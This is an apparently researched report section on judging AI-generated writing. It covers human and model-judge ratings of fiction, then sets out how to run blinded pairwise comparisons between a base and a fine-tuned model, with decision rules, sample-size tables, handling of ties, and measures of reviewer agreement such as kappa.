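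*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) found much less difference. The study used 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of amateur fiction from Reddit, and another 100 written by five models. People rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including creativity, fluency and surprise, without knowing who or what had written them.

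In nine of the eleven comparisons, the average ratings for human and machine stories didn't differ significantly. Machine stories scored higher in the other two, elaboration (3.54 against 3.17 for human stories) and authenticity (3.50 against 3.27). With eleven comparisons, one or two such differences can arise by chance. The usual strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0045, and the reported values are 0.005 and 0.025.

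The stories may still have differed in quality, even though the difference in ratings wasn't significant. On creativity, the machine stories averaged 0.11 points higher. The standard errors give a 95% range for the true difference of about 0.14 points in favour of the human stories to 0.36 in favour of the machine stories. A large human advantage, like the one in the film plots, would not fit these ratings. However, the human writers here were amateurs posting on Reddit, who were much weaker competition than screenwriters.

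General readers can prefer a machine's story to a human's. The Hindustan Times article *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* (2026) describes a blind test by Villanova University researchers in which people rated a machine's short story better and more absorbing than a human's. The test used one story of each kind, so the result may depend on those two stories.

### How model judges rate fiction

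Tutone and colleagues also had a language model rate the 200 stories on the same eleven qualities. It rated the machine stories higher on every one, and all eleven differences were statistically significant. The table shows how far the machine stories' average exceeded the human stories' on five of these qualities.

| Quality | Machine lead, rated by people | Machine lead, rated by the model |
|---|---|---|
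| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |

The gap in creativity is about the same size in both columns. It was significant only for the model judge because that judge's ratings hardly varied. Its ratings of human stories averaged 4.90, and it gave every machine story a 5. On nine of the eleven qualities, however, the model judge's ratings leaned further towards the machine stories than people's did, which is good evidence that the judge was biased on this set of stories.

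The perfect scores may be a bigger problem than the bias for anyone checking a fine-tuned model. The judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 on six qualities, including fluency and originality, even though five different models wrote them. If a developer used this judge before and after fine-tuning, both versions would probably score 5, however much the writing had changed.

The judge's ranking of the human stories also matched people's poorly. Tutone and colleagues measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, and found 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Repeated grammar didn't predict people's ratings well either. Stories with more repetitive grammar were rated slightly higher for elaboration, and a story's density of templates had no significant link to its ratings for creativity.

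Model judges differ in whether they rate human or machine text higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge that Lu and colleagues found, gave human film plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and machine plots 2.02, so its ranking of the two groups matched the annotators'. But it judged single plots poorly. When the researchers counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, three of the 150 human plots passed and none of the 150 machine plots did.

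One of these judges accepted nearly everything and the other almost nothing. The models, instructions and texts all differed, so these results can't show which of these caused the gap. But they weaken other findings that rely on a model to judge fiction, such as the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that GPT-4.1-mini strongly preferred the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models' stories. Readers might also prefer those stories, but a model judge's preference is weak evidence of that.

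### Readers who want different things

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that conflicting results are what one should expect if readers value different features of a text. In the simplest version of their account, a reader gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

reader's score = sum of (weight × amount of the feature)

In a made-up example, a smooth but thin story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.2 for development of its theme, and a rougher but richer story scores 0.5 and 0.9. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.8 and theme a weight of 0.2 scores the thin story 0.76 and the rich one 0.58. A reader with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 scores them 0.41 and 0.78. Both readers notice the same things and apply their standards consistently, but they prefer different stories. If eight out of ten readers use the first set of weights and the other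 two use the second, the thin story gets 80% of the votes.

Marco and colleagues looked for such weights in real readers, using five earlier collections that together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded which features its predictions relied on most.

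The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The second, mainly experts, gave more weight to how a theme develops, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through the story. Each group tends to prefer machine text when it has the features that group values. If fine-tuning makes prose smoother and more predictable, it could please the first group while giving the second less to value.

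This fits the split between Chakrabarty and colleagues' two groups, but the five collections can't establish it on their own, because different readers judged different texts. Of the 78 lay readers, 68 were business students who compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small fine-tuned model. The 13 critics and professional writers read GPT-4's synopses alongside those of the novelist Patricio Pron, or machine stories alongside fiction from the *New Yorker*. A feature also can't help predict a reader's choices if it barely varies across the texts that reader saw. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the collections rather than the people.

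Chakrabarty and colleagues show that experts and general readers disagree about the same texts, and Marco and colleagues offer a plausible explanation.

### What applies to a fine-tuned model

None of these results measures how much training against a check harms a model's writing. The recent models in these studies, such as GPT-4o, had already been fine-tuned, and no reader saw what they wrote before that. The experts' 27% could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also help, since the same experts preferred GPT-4o's excerpts after the researchers fine-tuned it on a single author's books.

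The split between readers probably does carry over. It appeared when two groups read identical texts, and it seems to come from what they value rather than from which writers were compared. A developer who asks only one group could miss a loss of quality that experts would notice, or reject a change that most users like. The text should be judged by the people it is meant for. New volunteers should judge the food bank's notes, because whether they can shelve the tins matters more than what a novelist thinks of the writing.

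The size of readers' preference between GPT-4o's writing and an MFA student's doesn't carry over to comparisons between a starting model and its fine-tuned version. Those two models usually have much more in common, so readers may find the choice harder and split more evenly. There are few human ratings of the same model before and after reward training, and those in Li and colleagues' study came from the paper's own authors.

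### Does the prose grate because readers see so much of it?

Perhaps a stock paragraph is adequate prose, and people object to it only because they have read so many like it. AI text is common enough for this to happen. According to the Hindustan Times, Pangram's developers found that 41% of longer posts on LinkedIn used AI.

Several findings fit this view. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, people rated replies one at a time and gave the templated ones higher empathy ratings than human replies. General readers in blind tests often like machine text when they see only a few pages of it. The cliché result is also partly about exposure, because a cliché is a phrase that has lost its force through overuse. Someone who had never read "a testament to the" would have no reason to find it stale. The experts may have penalised such phrases more heavily just because they had read more fiction or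 more machine prose.

A reader may recognise a novelist's style within a paragraph and still enjoy the tenth book, so a recurring style can't be enough to make prose tiresome. The difference may be that a good writer adapts their habits to new material, whereas the opening of the stock food-bank note would suit a library with one noun changed. If so, the fault is already present in a single note, and repeated exposure gives readers enough examples to notice that the opening isn't specific to food banks.

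But the comparison with novelists is not quite fair. People choose which novels to read, space them out and give up on authors who bore them, so novelists who still seem fresh after ten books are being judged by the readers who didn't tire of them. Readers can't choose the style of every email and product description they see. Familiarity can also make people like text more, as in the preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues describe. Liking might rise over the first few encounters and fall after many.

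Seeing many similar texts does not explain every complaint. An expert who asks what tarot cards have to do with an email's subject line is raising an objection that applies on first reading. Exposure better explains complaints about an opening or closing line that would pass unnoticed in a single text.

Suspicion that AI wrote the text may also cause everyday irritation. Colleen Kirk, a professor at the New York Institute of Technology, told the Hindustan Times that a company that used AI to apologise for a bad policy would risk provoking "moral disgust". Even a well-written apology could provoke this reaction, because people would be objecting to the use of AI. Complaints on social media can't be used to separate this reaction from boredom with the style, because the people complaining usually believe they know the source.

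The blinded studies remove that suspicion, but they varied the texts or the readers, not how much similar prose a reader had already seen. An experiment could vary this exposure by randomly assigning readers to three groups. One group would read 30 texts from the model, another 30 by a single skilled writer, and the third 30 by many different people. All three would then judge the same unlabelled pairs. If exposure is the cause, the first group should choose the model's new texts less often than the third does. The second group would show whether readers also tire of one person's style.

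Existing data may allow a rougher test. Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts judge excerpts in batches of ten pairs and published the individual judgements. If the files preserve the reading order, anyone could check whether experts chose the machine-written excerpt less often by the tenth pair than at the first. Most people read far more of such prose in a day than ten pairs contain, so finding no change would not rule out a slower effect.

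## How is a blinded comparison run, and how large a preference should be required?

To find out whether fine-tuning has helped or harmed a model's writing, a developer can show readers two answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, without labeling them, and ask which they prefer. Out of 100 independent choices, the fine-tuned model needs about 61 wins to show that readers prefer it at all. If the aim is only to rule out a win rate below 45%, 56 wins are enough.

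### Running the comparison

The food bank could compare its two models like this:

1. Write down the question the comparison has to answer, the number of judgements, how ties will count, and the result that would justify keeping the fine-tuned model.
2. Collect prompts that resemble real requests and played no part in the fine-tuning.
3. Generate one answer per prompt from each model, with the settings that users would get, and keep every answer, including the bad ones.
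4. Remove model names, file names and anything else that identifies the source.
5. Show the two answers side by side. For each pair, choose at random which goes on the left, and shuffle the pairs for each reader.
6. Ask first, "Which of these would you rather give to a new volunteer?" Allow "no difference" as an answer.
7. Only then ask about particular qualities, such as accuracy, length or tone.
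8. Apply the rule from step 1 once all the planned judgements are in.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used much the same method, though they didn't allow ties. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before the study, and randomised the order of the pairs and the side each text appeared on in every trial. Their analysis of 10,920 judgements accounted for each reader judging many pairs.

The developer sets the rule before the comparison because setting it afterwards gives several chances at a good result. Suppose the food bank compares five fine-tuned versions with the starting model in separate tests, and none of them is better. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one is about 12%. The software library *evalci* (2026) addresses this by applying a correction, such as Holm's, to every comparison made. With five comparisons, the strictest step of Holm's method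 would require 64 wins out of 100 instead of 61.

Hand-picking answers changes what the win rate measures. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as an average over prompts, each model's answers and readers' choices, with each answer weighted by how often the model would produce it. They prove that only scores of this type are consistent with both what readers prefer and how often each text occurs. If someone picks the best of ten answers, the win rate reflects the picker's choices as well as the model. Any win rate also applies only to the opponent and the kind of prompts used.

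The choice of prompts affects how easily a comparison detects a difference. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) compared human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, with votes on MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the Arena. Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences easier to detect by producing larger preferences, but the claim of larger preferences is doubtful because his table shows slightly smaller ones on MT-Bench at all three points it reports. A result on curated prompts also may not hold for the requests that people actually send.

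Each model's text should appear on a random side, because some readers favour one position. Pan writes in *The AI Taste Problem*, a blog post from April 2026, that the effect can exceed ten percentage points, but gives no source for that figure. Randomising keeps this bias from helping either model but doesn't remove it. If readers pick the left-hand text regardless of its content 20% of the time, a true preference of 60% will appear as 58%. Pan recommends showing each pair twice with the sides swapped and keeping only consistent choices. That works for model judges, but people will often remember their first choice.

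Practice varies on when to ask the overall question. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5, could then label common faults, and gave their preference last. Pan prefers several narrow questions, such as which text is clearer, because readers can answer them more consistently. But listing qualities also signals to readers what they should value. In the rubric experiments described earlier, three model judges reversed their overall verdict when given the rubric. People may be harder to sway, but another reason to ask the overall question first is that the fault in formulaic text may not be on the list.

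### Length and formatting

Blinded readers can still see an answer's length and layout. They may take length or headings as signs of thoroughness, but the people in Li and colleagues' study marked down the longest answers, so length can count for or against a model.

The simplest way to see how length influences the result is to split the pairs by whether the notes differ in length. Suppose readers compare 200 pairs of food-bank notes. In 120 pairs, the fine-tuned model's note is clearly longer, and it wins 84 of them, or 70%. In the other 80 pairs, the notes are about the same length, and the fine-tuned model's note wins 40. Its overall win rate is 62%, but it is 50% when the notes are about the same length.

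A regression uses all the pairs at once:

log(w / (1 − w)) = a + b × (difference in length)

Here w is the probability that a reader prefers the fine-tuned model's note, and b measures how strongly length affects the choice. When the lengths are equal, only a remains, and if a is zero, w is 50%. The equation can include other terms, such as the difference in the number of headings or bullet points. AlpacaEval 2's adjustment for length has the same purpose.

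A developer should report both figures, because they measure different things. The 62% is how often readers prefer the notes as the models write them. The 50% estimates how often they would do so if the lengths matched. It is less certain because it rests on only 80 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 61%.

Adjusting for length can also hide the fault the comparison was meant to find. If fine-tuning has made the notes too long and readers dislike them for it, holding length equal removes that effect from the result. The adjustment is also unreliable when the lengths hardly overlap. If one model writes about 700 words and the other about 200, few pairs are close in length, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve the analyst assumed. In that case, a second comparison with the same word limit for both models and the formatting stripped from both answers would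 be more informative. The unadjusted result matters most for deciding which model to release, because readers will receive the text at the length the model writes.

### When readers learn the pattern

A stock opening can let volunteers tell the two models apart even when the names are hidden. After ten pairs, for example, a volunteer may notice that one note in each pair calls some task "not just a chore", and recognize that model's notes from then on.

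The evidence that a recognisable style spoils blinding is indirect. The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study tended to reject excerpts that a detector flagged, and the researchers who planted habits in a model could reliably recognise those habits. But neither result shows that readers in a comparison use style to identify the system.

If readers recognise the stock opening and dislike it, their choices should show it. Recognition becomes a problem when a reader stops comparing the notes and votes on a belief about their source, for instance that the smoother one must be AI and therefore can't be trusted. A reader who has made up her mind about the opening may also give the same verdict forty times without weighing the rest of the note, and those forty verdicts contain much less information than forty independent ones.

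Giving each reader only a few pairs helps with both problems. A hundred readers who judge five pairs each have less chance to learn the pattern than ten readers who judge fifty. The food bank could also mix in pairs from other models, so that the notes don't fall into two obvious types, and it shouldn't tell readers that one of the models is new. After the last pair, it can ask them to guess which notes came from the fine-tuned model. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they could recognize its notes even with the names hidden, so the comparison wasn't blind.

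The food bank can then compare readers' first choices with their later ones. If a preference grows during the session, readers might be tiring of the style, which matters if real readers will see a lot of it. They might also have identified the source and be voting on that. Readers' guesses about the source help separate these explanations, because those who guessed wrongly can't have been voting on a correct belief about it.

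### Comparing batches

Comparing single pairs also hides repetition across texts, as does any check that takes one text at a time. Suppose a model can write notes in five styles, and notes in each style beat the starting model's notes 60% of the time. Its win rate is 60% whether it uses all five styles equally or only one of them for every note.

To catch repetition, the food bank could give both models the same eight prompts, so that neither set of notes looks more varied just because its subjects are. The reader would see the fine-tuned model's notes on one side and the starting model's on the other, and choose which set they would rather put up around the warehouse. The sides must still be assigned at random.

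A small set may not show the pattern. If 30% of a model's notes use the stock opening, a set of three will contain it at least twice only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for a set of eight. But larger sets require more notes for the same number of judgements, because a choice between two sets counts as one judgement whatever their size. A hundred independent choices between sets of eight would take 800 prompts and 1,600 notes.

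Running both kinds of comparison is useful because their results can differ. If the fine-tuned model does as well as the other model in single pairs but loses when readers compare sets, repetition is the likely cause. If it loses in single pairs too, something is wrong with the individual notes. Which result matters more depends on whether people will read one note, as a new volunteer may, or all of them, as the shift leader does.

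### Three decision rules

A developer might want to know whether readers prefer the fine-tuned model, whether they prefer it by enough to matter, or whether it is at least not much worse. Each question requires the true win rate to exceed a different threshold. With a margin of five percentage points, the thresholds are 50%, 55% and 45% respectively.

Statisticians call the last of these a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out formally. The test assumes that the new model is worse than the old one by at least the margin, unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. This suits a developer who fine-tuned a model to pass more checks and only needs to know that the writing isn't much worse.

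At the usual 5% two-sided level, each rule requires a number of wins that would come up at most 2.5% of the time if the true win rate were exactly at the limit. For 100 independent decisive judgements, the binomial distribution gives:

| Rule | Limit | Wins needed out of 100 | Chance of that many wins at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than even | 50% | 61 | 1.8% |
| Better by more than 5 points | 55% | 66 | 1.7% |
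| Not worse by 5 points or more | 45% | 56 | 1.8% |

A common approximation based on the normal curve gives 60, 65 and 55 wins, but the exact chance of reaching those totals is between 2.7% and 2.8%, slightly above the rule's limit. Some studies test non-inferiority more leniently, using a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. Under that standard, 54 wins would rule out a win rate of 45% or less.

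If the fine-tuned model wins 58 times, it satisfies only the last rule. The food bank could then say that the true win rate is probably above 45%, but not that readers prefer the new notes. It could say that fine-tuning had done harm, meaning that readers prefer the starting model, only if the fine-tuned model won 39 times or fewer.

Falling short of 61 wins doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a non-significant result can also come from having too little data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes this point about non-significant results in general. With 55 wins, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Two models can be called equivalent only if the whole interval lies between the two margins, here 45% and 55%. A hundred judgements are too few to show this, because they give an interval about 20 points wide and the margins are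 only 10 points apart. In simulations of a test for replacing human annotators with language models, *AltRA-Test* (2026) likewise found that showing equivalence took substantially more items than showing non-inferiority.

### How many judgements are needed?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A test with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

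Small samples also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With 25 judgements, a system must win at least 18 (72%) for the result to be significant. If the true preference is 65%, any significant result in favour of the better system will therefore overstate it.

The number of judgements needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.8416 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − L)²

where L is the limit set by the rule and p is the true win rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided level and the 0.8416 from the aim of 80% power. For a true win rate of 60% and a limit of 50%, the top of the fraction is (0.980 + 0.412)², or about 1.94. Dividing that by 0.1² and rounding up gives 194.

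The table shows the number of decisive judgements needed for 80% power under each rule. A dash means the true win rate doesn't exceed the limit, so no number of judgements would be enough.

| True win rate | Better than even | Better by more than 5 points | Not worse by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | – | 780 |
| 55% | 783 | – | 195 |
| 60% | 194 | 770 | 86 |
| 65% | 85 | 190 | 48 |
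| 70% | 47 | 83 | 30 |

An exact test may need a few more judgements. Lee's simpler formula calculates the spread of the votes as if the true rate were always 50%, and gives 785, 197, 88 and 50 judgements for the first rule. The two formulas give similar numbers. The distance between the true rate and the limit matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

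A hundred judgements are therefore enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one. If readers truly prefer the fine-tuned model 60% of the time, it has only a 46% chance of reaching 61 wins. If the two models are truly even, the fine-tuned one has about a 14% chance of reaching the 56 wins needed to show it isn't worse by five points or more, so a developer who uses 100 judgements will usually fail to rule out that much harm even when there is none.

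The formula requires the true win rate, which is unknown beforehand. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, so the formula gives a sample size of about 731 judgements at 90% power. But with only 50 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. If it were 70%, 66 judgements would be enough, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. A pilot can reveal a very large preference or a confusing question, but it can't reliably determine the sample size. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible values. The developer can then choose enough judgements to detect the smallest preference worth acting on.

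In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, 6 of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes per pair had win rates between 40% and 60%. The median for all 34 was 32 percentage points from an even split, a preference large enough to detect with only a few dozen votes. Those pairs are usually unrelated models, though, and the preference between a fine-tuned model and the version it came from may be much smaller.

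Few published evaluations use power analysis to choose a sample size. In papers from a major language-technology conference in 2019, Card and colleagues found that 69% of the comparisons based on human ratings used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could detect only large differences unless ratings varied little. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting such studies, includes a question about the statistical power of the sample. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues examined how papers from 2023 to 2025 described human evaluation of longer texts, and read 284 of them in full. They found that using power analysis to choose a sample size was still exceedingly rare.

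### What to do with ties

Suppose 100 readers each judge one pair of notes, and the fine-tuned model gets 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties. If the food bank drops the ties, the win rate is 45 out of 75, or 60%. If it counts each tie as half a win, as the Command A team did, the rate is 57.5%. If it treats ties as failures, the rate is 45%. All three rates come from the same votes, so the food bank has to decide in advance how to count ties.

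The first two methods give almost equally strong evidence on whether readers have any preference. Counting ties as half brings the win rate closer to 50%, but it also reduces random variation, because a half is closer to the average score than a win or a loss is. An analyst who treats the 57.5 as 57.5 wins out of 100 choices without ties ignores that reduction and understates the evidence.

Lee's figures for ties have this problem. Counting ties as half lowered the preference in a typical hard-to-separate pair from 13.3 to 10.5 points, which he reports raised the number of judgements needed from 186 to 300. His formula assumes that every judgement is a straight choice between two texts, so it probably overstates the increase. Ties still mean that more judgements are needed. A developer who needs 194 decisive judgements and expects 20% ties has to collect about 243.

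Forcing readers to choose increases the number of judgements needed. Readers with no preference would have to guess, and if they guess evenly, the 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties become about 57.5 wins and 42.5 losses. The guesses add noise, so detecting that preference with 80% power would take about 347 judgements, compared with about 259 if readers can declare a tie. Allowing ties also shows how many readers saw no difference. A developer should report that number, because a 75% win rate means little if it comes from six wins, two losses and 92 ties.

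When the question is whether the new model is not much worse, ties are useful evidence, and dropping them can reverse the answer. Suppose the test must rule out a win rate below 45%, and 200 judgements give 20 wins, 24 losses and 156 ties. Without the ties, the win rate is 45%, with an interval from about 31% to 60%, so the model fails. With each tie counted as half a win, the rate is 49%, with an interval from about 46% to 52%, so the model passes. Counting ties makes more sense here because most readers saw no difference between the notes. But it changes what the 45% limit means, and the food bank would have to choose this method before seeing the votes.

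*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a tie often reflects the prompt rather than two equally good models. In three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a tie. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on those with the most objective answers, as labelled by GPT-4.1. The gap between the models' overall ratings made little difference. Lee, however, finds that ties are more common between models with win rates near 50%. Both findings can be true, because models with similar overall ratings may still do well on different prompts, and because Lee compares whole pairs of models while Tang and colleagues compare single votes. A set of very easy prompts will therefore produce many ties and waste readers' time.

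### Repeated prompts and readers

The sample sizes above assume that each judgement is independent. Five readers' judgements of the same two notes are not, because the readers are reacting to the same strengths and mistakes. One unusually bad note can lose all five votes, and those votes are little evidence of how good the model's other notes are.

The effective number of judgements is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

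where m is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgements of the same prompt. Suppose the food bank uses 20 prompts with five readers each, and ρ is 0.3. Its 100 judgements are worth about 100 / 2.2, or 45 independent ones. To beat 50%, the fine-tuned model would need about 65 wins instead of 61. If readers always agreed about a pair, the 100 judgements would be worth only 20.

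Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty of a test's average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, which measures that uncertainty, about three times as large. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, the test contained about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

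Lee found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena because nearly every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt, which left little repetition to correct for. That isn't the case in most planned studies.

Judgements by the same reader are also related. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations using real ratings of safety and offensiveness. In one collection, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. Ignoring who gave each rating had made results look more certain than they were. The size of the effect may differ for choices between two texts, which this study didn't test.

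If one reader makes every judgement and the correlation between that reader's choices is 0.05, the formula never gives more than 20 effective judgements, however many pairs the reader judges. This limit applies to conclusions about readers in general. A developer can still measure that one reader's taste precisely.

The best way to estimate an average win rate is usually to use a new prompt for each judgement and spread the prompts over many readers. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but they were studying how well a model reproduces the range of human opinion on an item, which requires many ratings of each one. If prompts have to be reused, the analyst can average the votes for each prompt and treat each average as one observation. If readers also judge several prompts, the calculation has to account for repeated readers as well as repeated prompts.

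### Choosing the margin

There appears to be no agreed margin for human preference between a fine-tuned model and its starting model. Recent studies set different margins for other measures. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 percentage points for accuracy, *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 for the share of programming tasks solved, and *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses 5 for the share of outputs that a model judge passes. These margins don't transfer directly to win rates. A five-point drop in pass rate means one more failure in every 20 tasks, whereas a 45% win rate for the fine-tuned model means that, out of every 100 readers, ten more prefer the starting model than the fine-tuned one. The win rate also doesn't measure how strong those preferences are.

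*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is costly. One way to apply this to preferences is to compare what readers gain and lose. Suppose each reader who prefers the new note gains G, each who prefers the old one loses H, and changing models costs C per reader. The change is worthwhile if

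w × G − (1 − w) × H > C

which means that the win rate w has to be above (H + C) / (G + H).

If gains and losses are equal and the cost of changing models, C, is a tenth of a reader's gain, the limit is 55%. If changing models instead saves that amount, perhaps because the new model's output passes more checks and needs less editing, C is negative and the limit falls to 45%. If a bad note does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the limit is 67% even when C is zero.

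The food bank can only guess at these values, but guessing makes it state what it is worried about. It should also keep rare, serious errors out of this calculation, because false advice about food safety might make the model lose only one comparison in a hundred and still be a reason to reject it.

The result can depend on the margin. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared the responses of eight language models with people's in an experiment on support for affordable housing, using a margin of 0.20 points on the scale of support. One model was close enough to people to pass. None would have passed with a margin of 0.10, and two would have passed with a margin of 0.25. The paper reports these alternatives but bases its conclusion on the margin set in advance. The food bank could do the same, so that its readers could see whether a slightly stricter rule would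 have changed the decision.

Smaller margins require many more judgements. If two models are truly even, a comparison needs about 191 judgements to have 80% power to show that the new one isn't worse by 10 points or more. A margin of 5 points takes 780, and a margin of 2 points takes about 4,900. A food bank that can collect only 200 judgements can still run the comparison, but it should state the 10-point margin, because the new model could pass even if it loses 59% of comparisons.

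## How far can one reviewer's judgement be trusted?

A careful reviewer can show which of two models they prefer, but judging more pairs won't show whether other readers would agree.

*ux-writing-1* describes a small case from June 2026, in which the developer gr33r fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to rewrite interface text such as button labels and error messages. One content designer compared the fine-tuned model's rewrites with the starting model's on 90 items kept out of training, with the model names hidden and the sides randomised. The designer preferred the fine-tuned model's rewrite 65 times and the starting model's 13 times. The designer had no preference on the remaining 12 items, 11 of which had identical rewrites.

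The fine-tuned model won 83% of the decisive judgements, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 90%. It would pass all three decision rules with a five-point margin. The two models' automatic scores were close, at 0.928 for the fine-tuned model and 0.917 for the other.

The model's page calls the reviewer an expert content designer. Copy Campfire, a public voting page for the two models, identifies the reviewer as the model's author. *gr33r/ux-writing-1* (Featherless AI, 2026), a page from a company that hosts the model, describes the single review in the plural, as "blinded human expert reviews".

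Hiding the names couldn't remove the influence of the maker's taste, because the maker had written or derived about 1,400 of the training pairs, and the model learned to write the way the maker likes. A high win rate is good evidence that the training worked, which may be all a team wants if it is teaching a model its own house style. It is weaker evidence of what other designers or the people who use the interface would choose. With one reviewer, nobody can tell whether there was a real improvement that the automatic scores didn't reflect or the reviewer has unusual taste.

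There are too few public votes to check the reviewer's judgement. Visitors to Copy Campfire submit their own text and vote before they learn which model wrote which version. In mid-June the fine-tuned model led by three votes to one, with four ties. About a week later it led by four to one, still with four ties. With only five decisive votes, the confidence interval for the rate at which it wins them is about 28% to 99%. If the two models were equally good, the fine-tuned one would still do at least this well 19% of the time. The nine votes may also come from fewer than nine people.

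### Why more pairs don't remove individual taste

One reviewer's win rate can differ from the average reader's because the reviewer happened to see unusual pairs, or because the reviewer has unusual taste. If each reviewer judges different pairs, the variance of the estimated win rate, which is the square of its typical error, is roughly

T² / R + w(1 − w) / (R × n)

Here R is the number of reviewers, n is the number of pairs each one judges, and w is the average win rate across all possible reviewers. T is the standard deviation of the win rates that individual reviewers would reach after judging an unlimited number of pairs. T² / R is the part due to differences in reviewers' taste, and it shrinks only when R grows. The rest is noise from the choice of pairs, and it shrinks when either R or n grows.

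Suppose the average win rate is 60% and T is 10 percentage points:

| Reviewers | Pairs each | Variance from taste | Variance from pairs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0024 | 11.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0024 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 3.5 points |

The typical error falls by only one point if a single reviewer reads ten times as many pairs, but by almost half if ten reviewers share the original hundred.

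The 10-point value for T is invented, and a developer with only one reviewer can't estimate the real one. In the interface case, the noise from 78 pairs is about 4 points. If designers' win rates varied by 10 points, the reviewer's win rate would typically differ from the average for designers in general by about 11 points. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes a randomly chosen reviewer and leaves out the bias that comes from the reviewer having made the model.

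Extra reviewers don't all have to read the same texts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of ratings. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, which supports using a new prompt for most judgements. Giving reviewers a few pairs in common would still show how far they agree.

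### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two volunteers judge the same 100 pairs of notes:

| | B prefers fine-tuned | B prefers starting model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers fine-tuned | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A prefers starting model | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. But each prefers the fine-tuned model 70% of the time, so even with unrelated choices they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

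kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. If each volunteer had chosen the two models equally often, the same 70% agreement would give 0.40.

Kappa can therefore look poor when nearly all the answers are the same. *PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case from a check on test materials, in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. The interface comparison could have a milder version of this problem, because two reviewers who each preferred the fine-tuned model 83% of the time would agree on 72% of pairs by chance. Anyone who reports kappa should also give the raw agreement and the counts.

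One-sided answers don't always explain a low kappa. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, copy-editors agreed at close to chance on which texts were slop. The researchers partly attribute this to the low share of texts labelled as slop, but 36% of articles is not very low. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be less sensitive to such imbalance, was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

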